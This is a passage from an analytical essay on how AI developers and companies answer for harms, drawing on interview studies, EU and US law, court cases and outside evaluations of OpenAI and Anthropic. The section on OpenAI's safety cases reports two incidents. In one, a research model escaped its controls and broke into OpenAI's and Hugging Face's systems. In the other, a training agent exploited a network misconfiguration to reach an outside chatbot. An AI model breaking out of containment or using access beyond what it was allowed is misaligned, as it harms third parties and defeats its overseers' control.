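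Griffin and colleagues found only three developers who knew nothing about the ethical debates in their field. Of the 37 who answered the question, 27 had been unsure at some point in the previous five years how to handle a dataset or model ethically. Fifteen had asked colleagues for help or said they would, 11 named their managers, and nine had nowhere to go for help. Only one mentioned the community the system affected, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics, although nearly a hundred existed for AI.

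The interviews also covered developers' authority to act on possible harms. Seventeen said they could pause a project or withdraw a module to investigate, 13 said they could only take the problem to a manager, and seven said they could not intervene. Participants thought that senior developers had more authority than junior ones, and that everyone had less once a system was in use. These answers are more encouraging than what Widder and Nafus heard, but the two findings are compatible, because a developer may be able to stop work on a module and still have no say in who uses it afterwards.

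Some developers also had the power to make ethical decisions but did not recognise those decisions as ethical. One described balancing a measure of safety against a measure of fairness while adjusting a system. This is a decision about whose interests matter more, but it is easy to mistake for an engineering problem.

Others recognised the problem but could do nothing about it. One participant had worked on a model that decided how much credit to give people with no credit history, and saw that it lent much less to women than to men. The participant told a manager, who replied, "Ah, it is what it is." Developers were supposed to say "It's the algorithm" instead of explaining what was happening in the model. This made the computer a scapegoat, even though the developer knew a better explanation.

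Griffin and colleagues distinguish dilemmas, in which people are unsure what is right, from cases in which people know what is right but cannot do it. Four participants described being in the second situation, and three of them left their team or company because of it. Leaving may relieve a developer's conscience, but the team or company then loses the person who noticed the problem.

Forty people is a small sample for a worldwide study, and those who volunteer to talk about ethics probably care about it more than most. The agreement not to discuss particular projects also makes it impossible to check how often the 17 had used their authority, although seven participants cited cases where developers had halted a project for ethical reasons.

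Managers sometimes say outright what they think a worker is responsible for. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work in the Production of Software Technologies* (2025) recounts a 2018 conversation with Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She and her colleagues had learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families at international borders, so they drafted a letter explaining why helping this client went against their values. Her immediate manager seemed supportive, but Francine summed up a chief officer's reply as "do your job". This is one person's account of one dispute, but it shows that someone can take responsibility for how customers use a product and find that her employer does not want her to.

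*Excuses, excuses* (2025) argues that it is morally unjustifiable for the marketplace to treat developers as marginal in moral decisions when they are central to the business and science of AI. The paper draws on Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles, such as a lawyer's, in which people claim that their job permits them to do what would otherwise be wrong. It also examines the excuses that come with the problem of many hands. It finds that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but lack a strong community to scrutinize their choices.

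Because *Excuses, excuses* relies on existing studies, it cannot confirm their findings. But its point about community helps explain why good intentions are not enough. In Raith's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin says that anyone who specialises in fairness soon discovers half a dozen definitions that no system can satisfy at once. A developer who has to choose among them alone and on a deadline will probably pick the one that is easiest to calculate.

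*Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) reviews the literature and names four barriers to responsible practice: perceived neutrality, lack of power to act, modularity and organisational culture. Ruster does not explain how she chose the literature, and her sections on neutrality and modularity depend heavily on Widder and Nafus. The review is therefore better evidence that their account has become influential than that other researchers have independently confirmed the findings of the earlier interviews.

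Ruster's evidence that developers lack power comes mainly from a 2023 study by Widder and colleagues. They found that software engineers could identify many ethical concerns without a checklist, but often could not resolve them. Some needed the money, some feared that no one would hire them again, and others needed to keep their jobs because of their visas. Objecting was hard in authoritarian workplaces and also in some friendly ones. Some engineers found it easier to raise concerns when they worked remotely and had fewer social ties to their colleagues. This complicates the relational case, because a developer's loyalty to her colleagues can compete with her responsibility to people outside the workplace.

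Developers may also have less power now than when most of these interviews took place. Berliner Gazette's *Tech Workers Against Big Tech?*, an essay drawing on 17 in-depth interviews, argues that tech workers could organise successfully because companies depended on their skills, and that AI threatens this bargaining power. Seventeen interviews are too few to measure how much power workers have lost. But if the essay is right, refusing a project or changing employers will be riskier for developers than it was for those Griffin interviewed, whatever they believe about their responsibility.

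### Duties without developers

Academics can leave developers out too. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, studied the titles and abstracts of 366 publications on generative AI in higher education from between November 2022 and August 2026. Poudyal counted how often they mentioned different actors, recorded which verbs followed, and read each statement of duty to see who it applied to.

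The texts mentioned AI 2,050 times but developers and other providers only 25 times. Of 166 expressions of obligation or answerability, two concerned providers.

| Who had the duty | Expressions |
|---|---|
| Institutions or policy | 37 |
| Assessment, curriculum or policy, standing in for institutions and educators | 30 |
| Educators | 20 |
| Researchers or authors | 18 |
| Students | 6 |
| Developers and other providers | 2 |
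| Nobody in particular | 33 |
| Other uses, including limits on the role of AI | 20 |

The phrases "responsible AI" and "responsible GenAI" appeared 83 times in total, usually without any indication of who was responsible for what. A sentence such as "outputs should be verified" similarly omits who should verify them. Widder and Nafus had noticed developers speaking this way. The translation engineer told them that his data "was taken from official available sources", without mentioning who had chosen it.

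Articles about universities can be expected to focus on teachers and administrators, so these figures do not show that people in general excuse AI companies. Abstracts also omit much of what an article argues, Poudyal's rules for matching actors with verbs could miss a connection in a long sentence, and nobody else coded the texts independently. Still, providers choose a model's training data and decide when to change the model, and these abstracts mostly present the results of those decisions as things that "AI" does. A lecturer who learned a good deal about her own duties from them would still learn very little about what to demand from the company that sold her university the chatbot.

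### Reflection within a framework and on it

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking, including developers, researchers, law enforcement officers and civil society workers. Almost everyone in this field has a strong moral purpose, so the interviews, held between October 2025 and February 2026, help test whether developers pass on responsibility only because their employers care about profit.

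Some of the developers still passed responsibility on to others. One technology developer said that ethics was a matter for the "applicator" of a technology, since its creator could not know how others would apply it. The toolmaker had told Widder and Nafus nearly the same thing several years earlier, so the neutrality thesis has survived in at least part of the industry. But the same developer still seemed to feel responsible for what happens, asking whether a tool would last long enough to do good or harm after its maker had left, and wishing to have seen the work through.

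Do-Ngoc and Carmel distinguish reflection within a professional framework from reflection on the framework itself. An investigator who gathered intelligence online checked data for bias and audited its sources. These precautions were serious, but they addressed the reliability of the information. The investigator saw protecting personal data "at all costs" as a hindrance and did not ask whether collecting so much of it was legitimate. Another participant, who built tools for police and border agencies, questioned the categories themselves. For example, a system that gives priority only to women and children cannot classify any man as highly vulnerable.

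A model that reflected the concerns of the person who questioned the categories saw little use, but other teams did change what they built. One team developing a tool for finding exploited workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided that photographs put workers at too much risk. Another team designed a support chatbot with no user accounts and a button for leaving quickly, because an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder.

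Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify three conditions that helped people act on their concerns:

- They had time and money to spare.
- They had experience of more than one professional world, or regular contact with the people affected.
- They had a mandate to act, in an organisation that would continue the work.

The team that rejected photographs worked in a research institute and credited that decision to its "luxury of time". A participant developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea concluded that the work required living alongside the people who would use the tool or be affected by it, but the fellowship funding the project provided no resources for this. The participant lost motivation and the prototype remained unfinished.

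These interviews update the older studies by showing that dislocated accountability also occurs among people who share a moral cause, so commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation for it. But the sample is small and its members do very different jobs. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not interview survivors of trafficking or watch anyone build a system. They relied on what participants told them, so the chatbot team may have reflected before designing, or it may have found its best reasons afterwards.

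### Social scientists in the laboratory

To find out whether reflection changes conduct, someone has to be present when people make decisions. Erik Fisher tried this in the 2000s by joining an engineering laboratory at an American university. He attended its meetings and regularly asked researchers about decisions they were making: what the opportunity was, what they were taking into account, what alternatives they had and what might result. He called the method "midstream modulation" because it is meant to adjust research between the decision to fund it and the use of its results.

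Fisher reported that his questions made researchers notice choices they had been making without much thought, and that some then changed their materials, experiments or safety practices. He was not there to approve or forbid anything. His account is better evidence than an interview about past conduct because he could follow a decision from one conversation to the next.

Daan Schuurbiers applied the method in two laboratories and published the results in 2011. He distinguished first-order learning, in which researchers improve how they pursue their existing aims, from second-order learning, in which they examine the values behind those aims. Do-Ngoc and Carmel make much the same distinction. Schuurbiers found that the conversations encouraged both kinds of learning, and thought second-order learning was more important for social responsibility. He recommended combining work in laboratories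 with action by institutions and policymakers.

There are several reasons to doubt that an AI company would get the same results. A laboratory researcher can often try a safer material next week without asking many people, but the bank's developers would need agreement from the data supplier, the head of lending and perhaps the bank's lawyers to remove postcodes from the loan software. The laboratories had also agreed to take part, whereas companies have trade secrets and release dates, and may not want an outsider asking about alternatives at every meeting.

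Safer materials also protect the people who handle them, so a researcher has a personal reason to switch to them. The bank's developers do not live in the neighbourhood where the software refuses loans, and might gain nothing by correcting it. Fisher and Schuurbiers showed that questions can help willing people see and use the choices they have. They did not test what happens when a change is expensive and all its benefits go to strangers.

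The trials were also limited because the social scientists who asked the questions judged the effect themselves, and only a small number of laboratories took part. A trial in an AI company could place a questioner in only some teams, decide in advance which decisions to follow, and have someone else assess the results. It should also record what managers do with developers' proposals. If developers proposed more changes but managers accepted no more than before, the conversations would have changed the developers' thinking but not the software.

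## What accountability would require of developers

When a manager ignores a developer's warning, the developer has done the right thing, but the software still harms people. Accountability has to change what the company does, whatever its developers believe. How much the company owes people depends partly on which account of responsibility one accepts, because instrumentalist, relational and reflexive accounts support different duties.

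### Duties from each position

Instrumentalists want to find the fault and stop it from happening again. Those who think AI is only a tool need to trace a harm to whoever built or used it badly, and those who think blame is justified by its effects need to reach whoever could prevent the next harm. The bank's developers would have to record which data and which software version produced each refusal, test the software on applicants from different neighbourhoods, and keep monitoring the results after release. Somebody would also need the authority to switch the software off.

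Developers can plan some of this before they write any code. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for software built around generative AI. An analyst sets out how the system works and what each person around it is supposed to do, then looks for places where someone is responsible but lacks the control or understanding to act. The analyst writes a requirement to fill each gap and records the reasoning in a table, which investigators can consult after a failure. At the bank, the analyst might notice that the loan officer has to approve each refusal but cannot see what produced the score. The software would then have to show her the main factors and let her overrule it. Experts scored these requirements higher on average than those from an older method on six of seven measures. But most participants in the study were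 students, and Mao and colleagues have not tested the method on a real industrial project.

A relational theorist would start with the applicant, who should get reasons he can understand and a chance to contest them before someone who can change the decision. The developers will probably never meet him, so most of their duty is to make sure the bank can answer him. They have to tell the bank what the software takes into account, what they did not test and how to correct a wrong record. If the loan officer has to ask the supplier, and the supplier says its model is a trade secret, the applicant doesn't get an answer.

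On a reflexive view, developers should also say in advance what they will answer for, without waiting for a court to decide, and revise this as they learn more. They should check that their contracts do not pass every claim on to customers. They should be willing to ask whether lenders ought to use postcodes at all.

Much of the daily work would be the same under all three views. A record of what led to a refusal helps an engineer find the fault and helps the loan officer explain the refusal. It also helps the supplier judge whether it has accepted too little responsibility. A company that can't do everything at once should probably start with these records.

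The views imply different duties after a repair. Suppose the developers remove postcodes and refusals in the neighbourhood fall to the normal level. An instrumentalist would ask for little more. But the old version refused hundreds of people, and a relational theorist would want the bank to write to them, explain what went wrong and offer to reconsider their applications. Someone who took reflexive responsibility seriously would ask why a newspaper found the problem before the bank did.

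These duties sometimes conflict. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Investigators learn things this way that nobody would otherwise tell them. A similar scheme for AI developers would satisfy an instrumentalist, but an injured person might learn less from it, because it would depend on keeping names and details confidential. A fair version could protect individual engineers from punishment and still require the company to tell the people it harmed what happened.

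### What strict liability reaches

Cooper and colleagues suggest describing any form of accountability by who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. One should also ask what happens to a company that answers badly or refuses to answer.

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), manufacturers must compensate people injured by their defective products even if nobody was careless. Products now include stand-alone software, software used as an online service, and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). An AI system's developer counts as its manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole sum from any one of them, so the claim does not depend on dividing the harm into shares. Companies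 cannot exclude their liability to the injured person by contract.

The directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Someone injured by an older product will still have to rely on the 1985 rules.

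Suppose an AI tool in a French hospital recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and the patient is badly hurt. She has to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury, which is difficult if nobody can see how the tool works. So once she makes a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume the defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but too technically complex for her to prove. The developer cannot dismiss the error as something the tool learned after sale, because courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective.

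None of this requires a theory of what people owe one another. A common argument for strict liability is that whoever profits from a product, and is best able to make it safer, should pay for the accidents it causes. Schlick or Smart could have accepted that argument, so critics of instrumentalism cannot claim that only a relational account makes developers answerable.

One defence reopens part of the responsibility gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify this.

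The directive does not help the refused applicant, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not economic loss or discrimination on its own. It covers the injured patient, but entitles her only to money. The developer has to disclose what the court needs to decide the case, but if the developer settles early, it may never have to explain the error to her.

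In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. Some papers still describe the proposal as pending or even as law. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025), published that December, refers to the EU's "forthcoming" liability directives, although one was already in force and the Commission had withdrawn the other.

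Czyszczoń wants lawmakers to classify AI systems by their complexity, autonomy and predictability. This could help a regulator notice when loan software has changed so much since its approval that it needs to be approved again. But the three factors describe only the software, so lawmakers would still have to decide who should answer to loan applicants.

### Reasons for the refused applicant

European data protection law is more useful to him. When software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, that person usually has the right to demand human intervention, to give their view and to contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The ruling extends the duty beyond the lender to the company that produces the score.

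The same court ruled in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach a result. The explanation has to be intelligible, so sending the applicant a mathematical formula is not enough. The ruling goes further than Coeckelbergh's reading of the law, although the company still doesn't have to show that its reasons are good.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of such software must manage its risks, keep technical records, tell the organisations that use it about its limits and monitor it after sale. If an applicant asks, a bank that uses the software must explain what part it played and the main elements of the decision. A company that breaks the main rules for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever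 is higher. But an amendment to the Act has postponed the requirements for credit software and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it may be of little use to applicants before then.

Under the Act, the developer answers to the bank and the regulator, and the bank answers to the applicant. This resembles the division of work that a relational theorist would suggest. Both fail when the developer tells the bank too little, because the loan officer can explain only what the developer has told the bank. The applicant can then complain to a regulator, which can investigate and impose a fine, but he has no right under the Act to question the developer directly.

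### Blaming the software in court

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, Moffatt could buy a ticket to travel and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline refused the refund because another page on the site ruled out bereavement fares for completed trips. When Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

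In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline tried to use the computer as a scapegoat, but the tribunal rejected this defence. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The decision did not address the liability of the chatbot's developers, because Moffatt had claimed only against the airline.

California has removed a similar defence by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can therefore still argue that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen the harm, which is close to Matthias's argument, and the jury would assess it.

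In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the developer of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, who had used it for months, killed himself in February 2024. She also sued Google. The defendants argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept this at such an early stage. The judge let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design, as distinct from the ideas its characters expressed, and a claim against Google as the maker of a component.

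Later that year Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. An instrumentalist would count this as a success, although the company was also under pressure from regulators and bad publicity. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Garcia was entitled to settle her own claim, but other parents whose children had used the app also had an interest in learning why the company had designed it that way, and they might have found out at a trial.

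| Law or case | Who must answer | To whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | The injured person, through a court | Compensation |
| EU data protection law | Whoever makes the automated decision | The person it affects | An explanation and human review, with fines for breaches |
| AI Act | Developers | Deployers and regulators | Fines, or removal from the market |
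| AI Act | Deployers | The affected person and regulators | An explanation, with fines for breaches |
| AB 316 | Developers, modifiers and users of AI | The person suing | Loss of one defence |
| *Moffatt* | The airline | Its customer | About 800 Canadian dollars |
| *Garcia* | The developer and a supplier | A bereaved mother | A settlement before trial |

These laws and cases mostly deal with people who already know that a product or decision has hurt them. They help less with models a company has not released, where outsiders may not even know what to ask about.

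### Safety cases at OpenAI

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published an account in August. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published independent investigations.

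OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed in September. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

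OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company handles a model from training to release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model moves from isolated research to use by staff, and then to public release. Reviewers must assess both the model and its safeguards before each move. The risk changes sharply when staff begin using the model, because it can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

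The document also describes a smaller escape on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two barriers. A central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

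An instrumentalist should be impressed that OpenAI traced the fault, repaired it and published figures that outsiders can compare with those from the next incident. The account is more credible because the two and a half hours it reports are embarrassing for OpenAI.

The forum is harder to identify. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. 日本時事新聞 reports that the advisory group also has the last word if staff disagree about whether to publish an incident. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, which protects against managers who would prefer silence. But all of these people are inside OpenAI or on its board, and none of these bodies gives a vote to a victim such as Hugging Face, which had an obvious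 claim to an explanation in July.

A stronger forum could stop a developer from going ahead, as regulators can in other industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator, and an operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case. OpenAI's reviewers can also object, but the people they object to can overrule them.

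An outside reader does not guarantee an honest argument either. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those who prepared its safety case had the documents, but had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, which is a good test of the barriers. Somebody also needs to look for flaws in the safety argument, and should not be denied promotion for finding them.

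OpenAI does have legal duties in this area. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes how its practices relate to the EU's AI Act and California's law on the most advanced models. The California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. The penalty is small for OpenAI, but a state official can demand it without the company's permission. OpenAI has also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, and says it wants mandatory national rules.

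### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), announcing that an outside team from METR would have access like that of employees. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would examine the information and tell the public what they concluded. Anthropic said they should have expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

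METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early, hard test of the arrangement. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters to the public because a company whose models help build their successors may move faster than anyone can check. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

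*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic and METR divided control over METR's work. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training and interviews with researchers. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse particular requests and decide what evidence to make public. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

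This reason has merit, because if speeding up AI research is dangerous, publishing a guide to doing so would be irresponsible. But a company that wanted to protect its lead over competitors would give the same reason, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot tell how much of it was withheld for safety and how much for competitive advantage.

METR had some protection against misleading redactions. It could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An applicant whose bank said it couldn't share its reason, but told him roughly what the reason concerned, would be better off than one who got a form letter, but he still wouldn't know the reason.

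The assessment did give the public information it would not otherwise have had. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was literally true of that indicator, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

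In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic does not always redact much, either. It had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered another part of the August report, but redacted nothing. METR had reported few important redactions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

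Critics doubt that any of this amounts to a check. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its services, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which is worth money. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also suspects that some of METR's funding comes indirectly from investors in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof that anyone intended this.

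METR's published disagreements count against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. But Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access while METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, which would be a problem even if everyone at METR were impartial. METR can question the company and judge its conduct, as a forum should, but the only consequence it can impose is bad publicity.

In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with a federal regulator and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. No embedded evaluator has comparable powers to suspend an AI company's operations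 or penalize it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* addresses some of these concerns. The company has admitted assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as well as METR, so it would have to end its work with several organisations to avoid criticism. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These rules still depend on the company's consent, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

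METR also represents people who never chose it. Cooper and colleagues allow a forum to include representatives of those at risk, such as advocacy groups, journalists and public officials. But people can usually dismiss a representative, or at least check what that representative did for them. One solution would be to let a public regulator see everything METR saw, under a duty of secrecy. Tax inspectors and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets. The public would still not see the evidence, but a regulator who answers to elected officials could compare it with the published conclusions and act on them.

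### What the duties cost

Developers could respond to liability by protecting themselves, as doctors sometimes do when they order tests mainly to avoid being sued. The bank's supplier might attach a warning to every score and make the loan officer tick a box to confirm that she has reviewed it. This would make her a moral crumple zone without giving the applicant a better decision. Developers who expect a court to read their test results may also run fewer tests or write less down. The Product Liability Directive partly counters this, since a court may presume that a product was defective if the company skipped legally required safety work or withheld evidence. Regulators could go further by treating companies more leniently for faults they find and report themselves than for faults they hide.

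Fear of liability may also keep useful products off the market. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients an abandoned diagnostic tool would have helped. A careful developer should therefore be able to avoid the heaviest penalties, but should still have to explain what went wrong. Explaining costs much less than paying damages and is unlikely to deter anyone who has kept good records.

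Small developers have a stronger complaint. OpenAI can pay people to write safety cases and four organisations can send assessors to read them, but a company with three employees would have little time left to build anything if it had to do this work. European law makes some allowances. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the defects. It can also agree by contract not to recover its losses from a small firm that supplied a software component. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small company is the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover, not the higher.

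These exemptions mostly put the burden on the company that sells the finished product, which is reasonable because it chose the parts and earns the money. But they leave some victims with nobody to claim compensation from. The directive also doesn't cover reputational harm, so Scott Shambaugh could get nothing under it for the attack on his reputation, whoever had built the agent. Relational and reflexive duties can fill some of these gaps without ruining anyone. A volunteer who publishes a model can say what nobody has tested, give an address for complaints, and admit when they don't have time to fix a fault.

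Consultation also places a burden on people, often those with the least time. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on public participation in urban planning, argued in 1969 that officials often invite citizens to speak without giving them any power over the result. AI developers could easily do the same. Under the AI Act, a bank that plans to use high-risk credit software will have to assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights and describe who may suffer harm, but it does not have to consult any of those people.

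An instrumentalist might consider a neighbourhood meeting worthwhile if the developers learn something from it. A relational theorist would also want the bank to answer each serious objection from residents, including the ones it rejects. On a reflexive view, residents should have some say over what the meeting is about, since a discussion of how to weight postcodes fairly already assumes that the bank will use them. All of this is possible only while the decision is still open. If the bank has already signed the contract, it should say so in the invitation, because residents might prefer to write to the regulator instead of attending.
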